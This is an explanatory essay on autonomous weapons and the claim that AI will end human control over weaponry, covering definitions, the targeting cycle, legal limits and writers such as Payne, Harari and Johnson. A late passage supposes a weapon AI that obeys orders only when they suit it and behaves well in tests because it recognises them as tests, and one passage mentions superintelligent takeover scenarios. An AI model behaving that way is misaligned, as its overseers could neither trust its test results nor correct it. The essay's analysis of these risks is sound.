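# Autonomous weapons and the claim that AI will end human control over weaponry

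## What is an autonomous weapon, and at which points can people control it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Examples include sea mines, which are more than a century old, and drones that run image-recognition software. Governments have discussed such weapons for over ten years at United Nations talks in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that covers weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Some strategists, historians and AI researchers have argued that AI will end human control over weaponry because it moves the decision to use force from a person to the weapon.

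"The end of human control" can mean that no person chooses the individual target, that a person approves each strike without really deciding it, that nobody controls the pace and course of a war, or that the weapon acts against what its commanders intended. A weapon may remove control in one of these senses but not the others, so the argument depends a good deal on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what role people still play.

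### The American and Red Cross definitions

The United States put its definition into policy in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The 2012 edition said "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the 2023 edition dropped the word "human", but it defines an operator as a person. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The definition includes weapons that a person can override. For example, a ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it, is autonomous because it can fire without any action by the sailor.

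A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. A gunner who sends a missile at a particular column of tanks is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, but the same missile is autonomous if the gunner sends it to look for any tank of that model. Homing missiles that lock on after launch are a borderline case. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in front of the seeker when it switches on. The crew then selects the target through its aim and timing, since the missile may be unable to tell the chosen tank from another.

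The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by how they work. The ICRC (2016) referred to autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. Software compares the readings with a generalised "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a paper for the British non-profit Article 36, presents the same sequence as sensor, analysis and force, with no person involved. According to the ICRC, the user therefore "does not choose, or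 even know, the specific target(s)", nor the precise time or place of the strike.

By this test a mine is an autonomous weapon, though a crude one. The test also covers close-in guns on warships, systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and dive on a target when their sensors find one. An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. A weapon that only navigates by itself does not qualify, nor does one that locks on to a target a person has already designated.

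Campaigners often use a narrower definition. *An introduction to the issue of Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2021), written for the Future of Life Institute, describes autonomous weapons as those that use AI to identify, select and kill human beings, which excludes ship guns and ordinary mines. Whether autonomous weapons are a century old or have just arrived therefore depends on the definition.

### Old weapons with nobody at the last step

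In 1907 states agreed at The Hague on rules for automatic submarine contact mines, including one that required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. In 1943 German and Allied forces began using torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, has an automatic mode in which its radar detects an incoming missile and the gun fires without an order from the crew. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition of roughly the same generation, circles until a radar starts transmitting and then dives on the signal.

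Each of these weapons responds to a signature that engineers fixed in advance: contact with a hull, propeller noise, the speed and heading of an approaching object, or the pulses of a radar. A homing torpedo fired at one chosen ship would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, but it too followed sound and could not check whose ship was making it. People kept the results tolerable mainly by choosing where the weapon would operate and what it could encounter there. Most armed forces still do this. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, because armies used them with far fewer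 restraints. The harm to civilians led a large majority of states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

If AI differs from earlier military technology, the difference must lie in what the weapons can attack and where commanders are willing to send them, because some earlier weapons also operated without a person at the last step. The ICRC sees both changing, with growing investment in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and weapons that can attack a wider range of targets.

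Machine learning is a large part of the reason, because it changes where the target profile comes from. Instead of writing down what a tank looks like, engineers can give a program many thousands of labelled images, some with tanks and some without. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. In use, the program gives each object in view a score, and the weapon treats any score above a set threshold as a match. Raising the threshold reduces how often the weapon attacks a tractor by mistake, but it also means the weapon fails to recognise more real tanks.

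This makes it possible to target things that have no distinctive signal, such as a lorry under trees or a man with a rifle, as well as radars, which reveal themselves by transmitting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) observes that the policy debate is chiefly about the prospect of weapons that can work in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people. But nobody can simply read the program to find the rule it uses to identify targets. The ICRC holds that a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain is indiscriminate by nature, and it is especially concerned about systems that go on learning after activation. A program whose training stopped before launch avoids the problem of continued learning, but it can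 still fail on scenes unlike its training images.

### The targeting cycle and its points of control

An attack follows a series of steps called the targeting cycle: find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess. American forces call these steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and informally call the series the "kill chain" (The Lightning Press, *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*). The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) placed the steps inside a longer planning cycle, which Blanchard and Bruun condense into four phases: commanders set objectives; staff develop target lists and match weapons to targets; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have taken shape well before then.

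People can act on an autonomous weapon at five points along the way.

People can first control an autonomous weapon when they design and test it. Engineers choose the sensors, the target profile, the threshold for a match and what the weapon does when the match is poor. The U.S. Department of Defense requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and try countermeasures, and further tests when the software changes.

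Then somebody orders the weapon's deployment, judging that it suits the place and the moment. The order comes with limits on area, time and type of target. American policy requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match its commander's intentions and, if it cannot, to break off or seek further input from the operator. The policy sets no maximum in hours or square kilometres.

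After launch, people can still supervise the weapon and abort the attack. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control through which to do so. The ICRC wants weapons that users cannot deactivate in time to have a mechanism that automatically destroys or neutralises them.

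*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts measures for human control into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment and controls through human supervision. Writers disagree about how far control at early stages can make up for less control at later ones. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that states may lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations, provided that people still make the critical decisions about when and how to employ them. By contrast, Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control in use. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, describes views of human control as ranging from a hand directly on the trigger to an engineer's choices in the code.

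Weapons are often classified by what a person does during the attack itself. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by default, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can do either. These terms are useful, but they describe only a small part of the weapon's cycle. A mine has nobody in or on the loop, yet people designed it, chose the field and laid it. The phrase "human in the loop" also has less legal weight than many readers think. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the 2023 edition does not require one either. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of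 force", which a commander may be able to meet before launch.

Much of the AI that militaries use does not fire weapons. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the order to attack to a person. Blanchard and Bruun explain that these systems can filter and flag information to describe a situation, forecast what an enemy will do, or recommend an action. An autonomous weapon operates only in the mission phase, whereas decision-support software can shape the target list long before anyone launches a weapon. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus, it can strike immediately. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person acts on it. That person is less likely to catch the mistake if affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In practice, the difference between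 the two kinds of system is less clear when an operator approves every suggestion, because the operator then adds very little control.

Neither the American nor the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon covers this software, although its role is growing. In April 2026 the US Department of Defense approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to using more AI to designate targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*).

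### What the law asks of the person who launches

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

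All three rules depend on someone knowing what is about to be attacked. Users of an autonomous weapon do not know this exactly, so the ICRC argues that they must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. It holds that the attack begins at activation, because that is the last moment a person can make this judgment, but acknowledges that others date the start of an attack differently. It is harder to dispute the ICRC's practical conclusion that a commander can foresee all the possible strikes only if there are few of them.

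### One loitering munition, two missions

Suppose that a reconnaissance drone has found enemy tanks in a wood near the front, and that no civilians are left there. An officer launches a loitering munition with three limits: it may search 4 square kilometres, for 20 minutes, and attack only armoured vehicles. On another day the same officer launches the same munition with different settings. It may search 400 square kilometres, for 10 hours, and its targets are people. In neither case will anyone approve the strike. These are the human choices that remain:

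| Point of control | 4 square km, 20 minutes, armoured vehicles | 400 square km, 10 hours, people |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Engineers can test the profile against a short list of vehicles | Engineers need a profile for "lawful human target", which depends on conduct and intent as well as appearance |
| Order to deploy | The officer knows roughly which vehicles are in the wood | The officer knows the district but not who will be in it by evening |
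| Limits | They exclude nearly everything except the tanks | They exclude very little |
| Supervision | One operator can follow the whole flight | Operators must stay alert for ten hours over ground they do not know |
| Abort | The flight soon ends anyway | Everything depends on a link that must hold all day |

The officer formally acts at the same points in both missions, but each choice settles a different amount. Multiplying area by time gives about 1.3 square-kilometre-hours for the first munition and 4,000 for the second, which therefore has some three thousand times as much opportunity to meet something unforeseen. Errors grow with the number of encounters. Suppose the software wrongly matches one harmless object in a thousand, a rate invented for illustration. If a dozen civilian vehicles stray into the small box, the chance of any false match is about 1 per cent. If 20,000 civilians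 live in the large one and the munition's camera passes over each of them once, the same rate produces about twenty false matches, though the flight ends at the first match, true or false.

Targeting people instead of vehicles creates a separate problem that a lower error rate would not solve. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in 20 minutes, but a person's status can change in seconds, through a wound or a surrender. In the ICRC's example, a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands may look much the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The ICRC would therefore prohibit the second mission, against people, outright. The first, against vehicles, is close to what it would still permit, given effective supervision and a way to deactivate the munition.

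Experts disagree about what limits to set on autonomous weapons. In January 2024, SIPRI brought government lawyers and advisers, academics, campaigners and ICRC staff to Stockholm to discuss two hypothetical weapons, an anti-armour loitering munition and an anti-personnel one. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) reports that the participants seemed to accept that people should make targeting decisions and that users must be able to anticipate and control what the weapon does. They differed over which targets to rule out, whether the weapons could ever be used where civilians are present, and which data-processing methods to allow.

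The two definitions also differ on the first mission. Under the ICRC's definition the munition is autonomous, because it strikes any armoured vehicle that fits the profile. An American officer could argue that it is semi-autonomous, because she selected one formation of tanks and drew the box so tightly that the munition was unlikely to meet any others. The second mission is autonomous under both definitions. It would no longer be autonomous if the munition had to send back a picture and wait for an operator's approval before every dive, even with the same airframe, camera and software.

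## Why would a weapon that decides for itself end human control?

An officer who sends a munition to search 400 square kilometres for ten hours leaves the software to find and attack somebody. People who expect AI to end human control over weaponry see this as an early step. Some argue that humans will be too slow and too few to direct fighting machines. Others think speed is a side issue, and that the important change is a decision to kill made by no human mind, which they consider new in the history of war.

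### Too many machines, too little time

In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Thomas Adams (2001), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, predicted weapons so fast, small and numerous that the battlefield would become too complex for people to direct. A press report that I. M. Esperto copied to a pilots' internet forum quotes him as saying that systems already under development would work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention". His argument applies even if the machines are neither clever nor rebellious. If a missile arrives before an officer can react, or if more drones are in the air than a staff can follow, people no longer make the individual decisions, even though their orders still assign those decisions to them.

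Adams wrote at an optimistic time for military robotics. In 2000 a US Senate committee had set the goal that a third of American deep-strike aircraft should be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within 15. The armed forces met neither goal, which counts against the timetable more than against the reasoning. Adams also limited his forecast to tactics, meaning how forces fight a particular engagement. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him suggesting that future generations may regard "tactical warfare as properly the business of machines". A government could leave all tactics to machines and still decide whether to go to war, what to demand and when to stop.

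Amir Husain, who founded an AI company, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, named this future "hyperwar". They define it in their book of that title as conflict in which human decision-making has almost vanished from the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, devised the loop as a model of combat in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, then starts again.

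If a person performs any of these steps, the cycle can run no faster than that person. People also get tired, unlike software. Husain and Allen cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who decided appeals wrongly when their glucose was low, a finding that other researchers have disputed. An army can copy software onto cheap hardware as many times as it wants, so the ability to make decisions is no longer scarce. A small force run this way could mass at one point, strike, and scatter before a larger enemy sent reinforcements. People would supply "broad, high-level inputs", and machines would then plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further human input. Husain's own company published the book, and he and Allen present this largely as a military advantage. An opponent of autonomous weapons could accept their whole description and find it alarming.

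### A decision that no human mind makes

The historian Yuval Noah Harari contrasts AI with older weapons in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*. "You invent an atom bomb, you decide which cities to bomb," he said, whereas an AI starts to make such decisions itself, which makes it an agent rather than a tool. He had used the same example on stage in London a year earlier, saying that atom bombs could not make decisions and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima, as Taylor (2023) reports in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for a bookseller, Harari says the main risk is that people will lose control of the technology.

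In the interview, Harari says AI will decide which books to print, which cities to bomb and, eventually, which new AIs to develop. These are very different decisions. An army that lets software pick among enemy radars has given up only one narrow choice, and it takes further argument to show that the software will end up deciding whether to go to war.

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy and psychology at King's College London, gives the fullest version of this argument. His claim is more exact than the popular slogan that AI is a third revolution in warfare. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Payne (2018) treats strategy as the purposeful use of violence under uncertainty, by "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds". Gunpowder, steam, rifles and tanks changed how people fought, but people still did the strategic thinking. Payne holds that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Bernard Brodie,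 a leading American strategist, reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete, but Payne thinks he was wrong. Deterrence depended on fear, resolve and guesses about what the other side would do, as threats always had. In the 1950s and 1960s, some theorists tried to replace this with game theory, in which each side calculates its best move. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the leaders were confused and afraid, and worked out what to do as they went.

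AI could do what the game theorists could not, because a machine can make strategic choices without any of these emotions. Payne sees danger in that. People fight harder to keep what they hold than to gain something new, which has favoured defenders. A machine without this tendency might attack more readily. War between people also stops short of total violence partly because the people fighting have limited aims, and a machine that misjudged those aims would lack that restraint. Payne therefore counts only two revolutions in strategy, the emergence of the modern human mind some 100,000 years ago and the arrival of AI.

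But Payne does not forecast that people will lose control of war. He wrote in 2018 that AI would enter at the tactical level first. In a 2021 podcast for the Carnegie Council, he expected humans to stay involved in strategy for the rest of his lifetime, because strategy depends on judging things like how hard an enemy will fight to keep a province, which he thought machines do badly. He said there has to be a "firebreak" where people step in, somewhere between strategic decisions and the algorithms that move forces around a theatre of war, but admitted it was not clear where.

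Ben Zweibelson goes much further in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), an essay in a Marine Corps University journal. He argues that humans remained the "sole decision makers" in war after the arrival of the stirrup, firearms and the atomic bomb, but that they will not have the same command over "weapons that can decide against what we wish". He expects operators to move from in the loop to on the loop, and later to fall "behind the loop", where they learn of machines' actions too late to affect them. In his most speculative scenarios, a superintelligent system takes over all important decisions and leaves humanity "under the loop". Zweibelson calls these scenarios hypothetical and places them decades away, though many AI developers would now expect them sooner.

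### The argument as four premises

None of these writers sets out the argument in steps. Put together, their texts yield this:

1. With every earlier weapon, a person made the choice to use force against the target.
2. AI puts that choice in the weapon.
3. Whoever makes the choice has control.
4. Military rivalry will make armed forces adopt weapons that choose for themselves.

It follows that human control over weaponry will end.

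The history comes from Payne and Zweibelson, and Harari most clearly states the idea that the choice moves into the machine. Adams, Husain and Allen explain why an army might feel it had to adopt such weapons. Without this premise about rivalry, the argument would show only that people could give up control if they chose to. Harari said in a talk reported by Taylor that developing a technology does not oblige anyone to deploy it. Big Think's *Hyperwar* gives the standard answer that if vast swarms directed by AI proved successful, other militaries might have to copy them to survive. It adds that this is probably decades away, if it comes at all. Whether speed, jamming and numbers force people out of the decision is an empirical question, and the other three premises can be tested without answering it.

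The argument depends on the premise that whoever makes the choice has control, but these writers defend it less than their other premises. The premise is also ambiguous, because an attack involves many choices: which target to strike, whether to approve the strike, whether to escalate or stop, and what the fighting is for. "The end of human control" means something different depending on which of these choices passes to machines.

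| What people lose | The choice that has moved | Who expects or fears it |
|---|---|---|
| No person chooses the individual target | Which object or person to attack | Harari; Husain and Allen; Adams, for tactical fighting |
| A person approves strikes but does not really decide them | The judgment behind a "yes" | Adams comes closest |
| Nobody steers the pace and course of a war | When to escalate, pause or stop | Payne, as a danger; Adams, in part |
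| The weapon acts against what its commanders intended | What the force is for | Zweibelson; Harari; Payne, in a weaker form |

Adams comes closest to the idea of empty approval because he wrote of "meaningful" intervention, which allows for people still intervening in name only. None of these writers makes empty approval central, though it may be the most likely outcome where armies promise to keep a human in the loop.

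Payne expects much the same future as Husain and Allen, but disagrees with them about whether people will still control the pace and course of war. Husain and Allen think people will keep steering it through broad instructions. Payne thinks the speed of AI decisions "threatens the human capacity to control strategic events". He compares automated military responses with the trading algorithms that have set off sudden swings in financial markets. If two navies each ordered their defence systems to answer any radar lock by locking on in return, and any shot with two, a faulty signal could start a battle in seconds. Neither government would have chosen to fight, even though every weapon did exactly what its commanders ordered.

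A weapon that ignored its orders would be a different problem. It might sink a single ship while humans kept firm control of the war's general course. Evidence for one of these outcomes is therefore not evidence for the others, although Harari and Zweibelson tend to move from the choice of a target to the fate of humanity within a paragraph or two.

### Does a mine already choose its target?

The historical premise looks doubtful for weapons other than the atom bomb, since homing torpedoes, the Phalanx and the Harpy can all work with no person involved in the last step. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the United States has had weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades, including the Bat, a glide bomb that steered itself to ships by radar in 1945 (CNAS 2021). *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation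 (ARI), adds the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems.

People handed control to weapons in stages. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, rifles, artillery and unguided bombs relied on a person for both aiming and firing. A laser-guided bomb steers itself, but a controller on the ground had to mark the target. With some later munitions, according to CNAS, a person selects a group of targets, such as a column of vehicles, and a carrier missile releases guided submunitions that each pick their own target within the group.

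People who lay a mine give up even more control, because they do not know who will step on it or in which year. If letting a weapon determine whom it kills ends human control, the first minefields already ended it.

A defender of the argument can answer that a mine does not choose anything. It reacts to pressure, as a trap does, and whoever set it made the choice. That is reasonable, but an image-recognising munition also reacts, attacking when a score passes a threshold that engineers have set. If reacting to a signal is not choosing, the munition does not choose either, and the premise that AI puts the choice in the weapon fails. If the munition does choose, it is hard to see why the mine does not, and then the historical premise fails.

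A weapon's choice is best treated as a matter of degree, measured by how much people have left undecided when they last act. Someone who lays a mine decides the place but not who will come or when, and anyone can state the rule by which the mine works. Someone who fires submunitions at a column of vehicles leaves open only which ones they will hit. With a learned target profile, the user knows neither the target nor the exact rule for selecting it. An AI system ordered to stop an enemy from crossing a river before Friday would have much more to decide: the targets, the means, the timing, and perhaps whether to attack at all or to destroy the bridges first.

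By this measure, a weaker form of the historical premise holds. People using earlier weapons mostly left little undecided, or left it undecided only within a confined place, such as the sea around a warship. Landmines are the main exception, and they show that users can lose control of a weapon that has no intelligence because it outlasts its purpose.

This correction weakens Zweibelson's and Harari's claims more than Payne's. Zweibelson's history is too sweeping, and his own essay lists missile defences that can fire under supervision without a person's approval. Harari's contrast depends heavily on his example, since a bomb that a crew must carry to a city has about as little left to decide as any weapon could. Payne concedes that guidance systems already made decisions on their own within limits that people set. But his claim is about strategy, which involves judgements such as whether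 an enemy is bluffing, and no mine, torpedo or ship's gun ever made those.

### Commanders have always delegated

Even the atom bomb involved some delegation. On 9 August 1945 the crew carrying the second bomb found their primary target, Kokura, hidden by cloud and smoke, so they flew on and bombed Nagasaki. They decided that morning which city on their superiors' list would be destroyed, yet nobody concludes that the United States had lost control of the weapon.

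Many armies practise "mission command", in which a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, quotes a military definition of control as a commander's authority over the activities of subordinate organisations, including responsibility for carrying out orders. A general keeps that authority after delegating, so control in this sense does not depend on who makes each choice.

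Authority alone is too weak a test, however, because a commander can have full authority over a weapon that does nothing she wants. Chin and colleagues propose a more demanding definition, in which people are in control if they can choose realistic goals that would not come about by themselves, and can reliably reach them. They break this into four requirements, which the example of the officer with the loitering munition illustrates. Suppose she wants to stop the tanks in the wood without harming anyone who has given up the fight.

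She must be able to set her goal and change it. If the tank crews surrender in the twelfth minute of a twenty-minute flight, she needs a way to call the munition back. She also needs a working control loop, in which something senses the situation, decides what to do and acts, repeatedly, until the goal is met. Here the munition does all of that itself. The system also needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, such as decoys, smoke or a stray tractor, which the study of control systems calls requisite variety. Finally, the munition's aim must match hers. The software looks for "armoured vehicle" as a stand-in for "enemy tank that is still fighting", but a tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender fits only the first description.

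If all four requirements hold, the officer controls the outcome even though she never picked a vehicle. By contrast, a pilot who aims by eye through broken cloud and hits a school that he took for a barracks made the choice himself but did not control the result. Making the choice is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control, and the premise that equates the two is false as it stands.

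The same paper treats control as relative to a level and to a person, so people can lose it at a low level without losing it higher up. An operator who watches a swarm attack without being able to affect it has lost control of the attack, but the general who ordered it may be getting exactly what he wanted. People can also lose control without machines gaining it, as in the example of the two navies, where neither side's software had any aims or gained anything.

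The definition is limited because it measures only whether people achieve their goal, whatever that goal is. A commander who aimed to kill everyone in a district, and whose munitions reliably did so, would be in full control. Chin and colleagues also let the meaning of "reliably" depend on the context and on the people who set the goal. The definition was never meant to satisfy people who hold, for reasons of law or human dignity, that a human being must weigh each killing. They consider the absence of a human choice wrong in itself, whatever the result.

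### When the subordinate is a machine

The comparison with soldiers shows that delegation can be compatible with control, but not that delegating to a machine is. Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose knowledge or interests differ. Payne uses the idea to distinguish two kinds of machine. Human principals fully determine what the first kind does, and it faithfully delivers what they intend. The second kind produces results nobody expected, either because the principals described their intention badly or because the machine developed motives of its own while trying to carry it out.

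Human agents go wrong in both ways too. Harari points out that dozens of Roman emperors were victims of their own generals, governors or relatives, while democratic revolutions toppled none. Payne notes that throughout the Cold War the officers in immediate charge of nuclear weapons might not have acted as their leaders wished. But societies have long experience of managing human subordinates through training, rank, shared customs and the threat of punishment. Those methods work imperfectly, and it is uncertain how many carry over to software.

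The hardest human ability to reproduce in a machine may be understanding aims that change. Payne observes that people often do not know what they want from a war, or how badly they want it, until the fighting has started. A lieutenant who grew up in the same society as her commander, and reads the same news, can tell that an order from Monday no longer makes sense on Thursday. Payne asks whether a machine in her place should act on what its principals wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what they would probably want later. Each choice might lead it to attack different people. He adds that AI systems do not readily settle for "good enough", whereas soldiers constantly do.

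An army can copy a machine decision-maker without limit, which Husain and Allen welcome, but copying makes the problem worse because it also copies any flaw in the software. A lieutenant who misunderstands an order makes a mistake in one place, whereas a software flaw appears everywhere on the same day and may leave the commander with no sound units to correct it.

A person who hands over a choice keeps control if she can set the aim, expect the agent to carry it out as she meant it, notice when something goes wrong, and change the order in time. How far a weapon allows this depends heavily on its builders. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. When a machine's principals direct it, they can lose control through vague orders, poor testing or lack of time. Armies can in principle address these problems by writing narrower orders,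 testing for longer, and refusing to use the weapon where nobody could intervene.

A machine with motives of its own would be much harder to manage. Better orders would not help if it followed them only when they suited it, and it might behave well in tests only because it recognised them as tests. In 2018, Payne saw "no credible, imminent prospect" of a malign machine. AI agents have since begun carrying out long tasks by themselves, and the behaviour of current models is now evidence on whether such a prospect is credible.

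### Johnson's case for human judgment

James Johnson, then a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Adams. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he argues that the spread of AI through armed forces will make human involvement in command more important. He starts from the same loop as Husain and Allen but thinks that people who want to speed it up have misread Boyd. For Boyd the crucial step was orientation, in which experience, culture and new information combine into a picture of what is going on. That picture determines what a commander notices and which actions she considers, so a force that goes through the loop quickly with the wrong picture only makes its mistakes sooner.

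Johnson distinguishes prediction from judgment. A prediction fills in missing information, for example that a convoy is 80 per cent likely to be carrying ammunition. Judgment is deciding what to do about it, given how bad it would be to hit a convoy that wasn't carrying any, whether truce talks are under way, and what the commander's superiors are trying to achieve. Automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgments are predictable, but in war the enemy tries to undermine both. Johnson cites Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who wrote that war is directed at something alive that reacts. A program trained on past cases will therefore face situations that the enemy has designed to be different from them.

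Johnson also borrows an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technologies. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next so quickly that a small fault can spread before anybody understands it. Johnson considers machine-learning systems tightly coupled, and concludes that commanders will need more intuition and freedom to act because they will have more surprises to contain. For the same reason, he doubts that armies can confine AI to tactics. Minor clashes can have strategic consequences, and machine analysis gradually shapes the human decisions based on it until the two are hard to tell apart. This is a serious problem for Payne's firebreak. Although Johnson defends the human role, his argument also comes close to the worry that people will approve strikes without really deciding on them.

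Adams or Husain could reply that human judgment can become more important and more scarce at the same time. A driver's attention matters more at 200 kilometres an hour than at 50, but it is also less likely to be enough. Johnson shows that armies will need human judgment, but not that they will make room for it, and he writes that competition is pushing them to adopt AI early for fear of falling behind. In 2022 he also described commanders' intentions, rules of engagement and moral leadership as things machines cannot handle. That claim needs retesting, because AI models have since become far more capable at open-ended work. His point about who should weigh the risk to the convoy does not depend on it, since a machine might weigh the risk well and still have no standing to do so.

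Machines already do much of the work in missile defence, where the data are good, the task is narrow and seconds count. Johnson's argument is strongest in a crisis between governments, where leaders have days and do not know what the other side wants. How far the argument applies therefore depends largely on how often war resembles each case. Trouble arises when the fast fighting sets off a slower crisis, or when leaders expect it to. In the Carnegie Council podcast, Payne recalled a tabletop exercise on a conflict in East Asia run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The players were to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. As he remembered it, they escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other had left more to its machines and would move first. As far as he knew, no computers took part and people made every decision. The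 exercise therefore suggests that believing machines are deciding on the other side can be enough to make people escalate faster, but it is not evidence of how AI behaves.

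## Is AI a third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear weapons?

Many people know the argument about AI and control over weapons only through the slogan that autonomous weapons are the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. The slogan spread through an open letter that AI researchers released at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. People who repeat it mean different things by "revolution", and only some of them are talking about control. Gunpowder is a useful test of the comparison because historians can trace its effects over several centuries.

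### What the letters and Lee meant by "revolution"

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) focuses mainly on how cheap the weapons would be. In the copy circulated by Stop Killer Robots (2015), an international campaign, it argues that autonomous weapons need no costly or rare materials, unlike nuclear weapons, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. It predicts that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. That copy lists about 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and 17,000 other signatories, and the total later passed 34,000. A Kalashnikov lets more people afford to fight, but a person still has to fire it. The letter's last sentence addresses control, calling for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

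Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, was the key organiser of a second letter in August 2017, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Experts Call on UN to Defend Against Killer Robots*. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* counted 116 company founders from 26 countries among the signatories. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) warned that the weapons "threaten to become" the third revolution because armies could fight on a larger scale than ever and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". This argument is close to Adams's and does concern control.

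Walsh has elsewhere described each revolution as a jump in the speed and efficiency of killing. He has also pointed out that one programmer could do harm that used to take an army, which someone had to recruit, feed and persuade. Soldiers can refuse an order, so replacing them with machines removes a check on their commander and might even increase the commander's own control.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, gives more weight to the decision to attack. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (Lee, 2021), he says a truly autonomous weapon searches for a person, decides to attack and kills "completely without human involvement". He treats landmines and guided missiles as a prelude. Yet his example of an autonomous weapon already in use is the Harpy, which is decades old and attacks radars rather than people, and many of his warnings are about cost. He says a hobbyist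 could build an assassin drone for less than $1,000 and that one such drone nearly killed Venezuela's president in 2018, but according to press reports, people flew the drones in that attack by remote control.

Lee also writes that a swarm of 10,000 drones, costing perhaps $10 million, could wipe out half a city. If each drone carried enough explosive to kill one person, as in the film he describes, the swarm could kill at most 10,000 people, or half of a town of 20,000. By the end of 1945, the Hiroshima bomb had killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people. On destructive power alone, such a swarm does not rank with nuclear weapons. It would still be frightening, because it could kill the people on a list and leave their neighbours unharmed.

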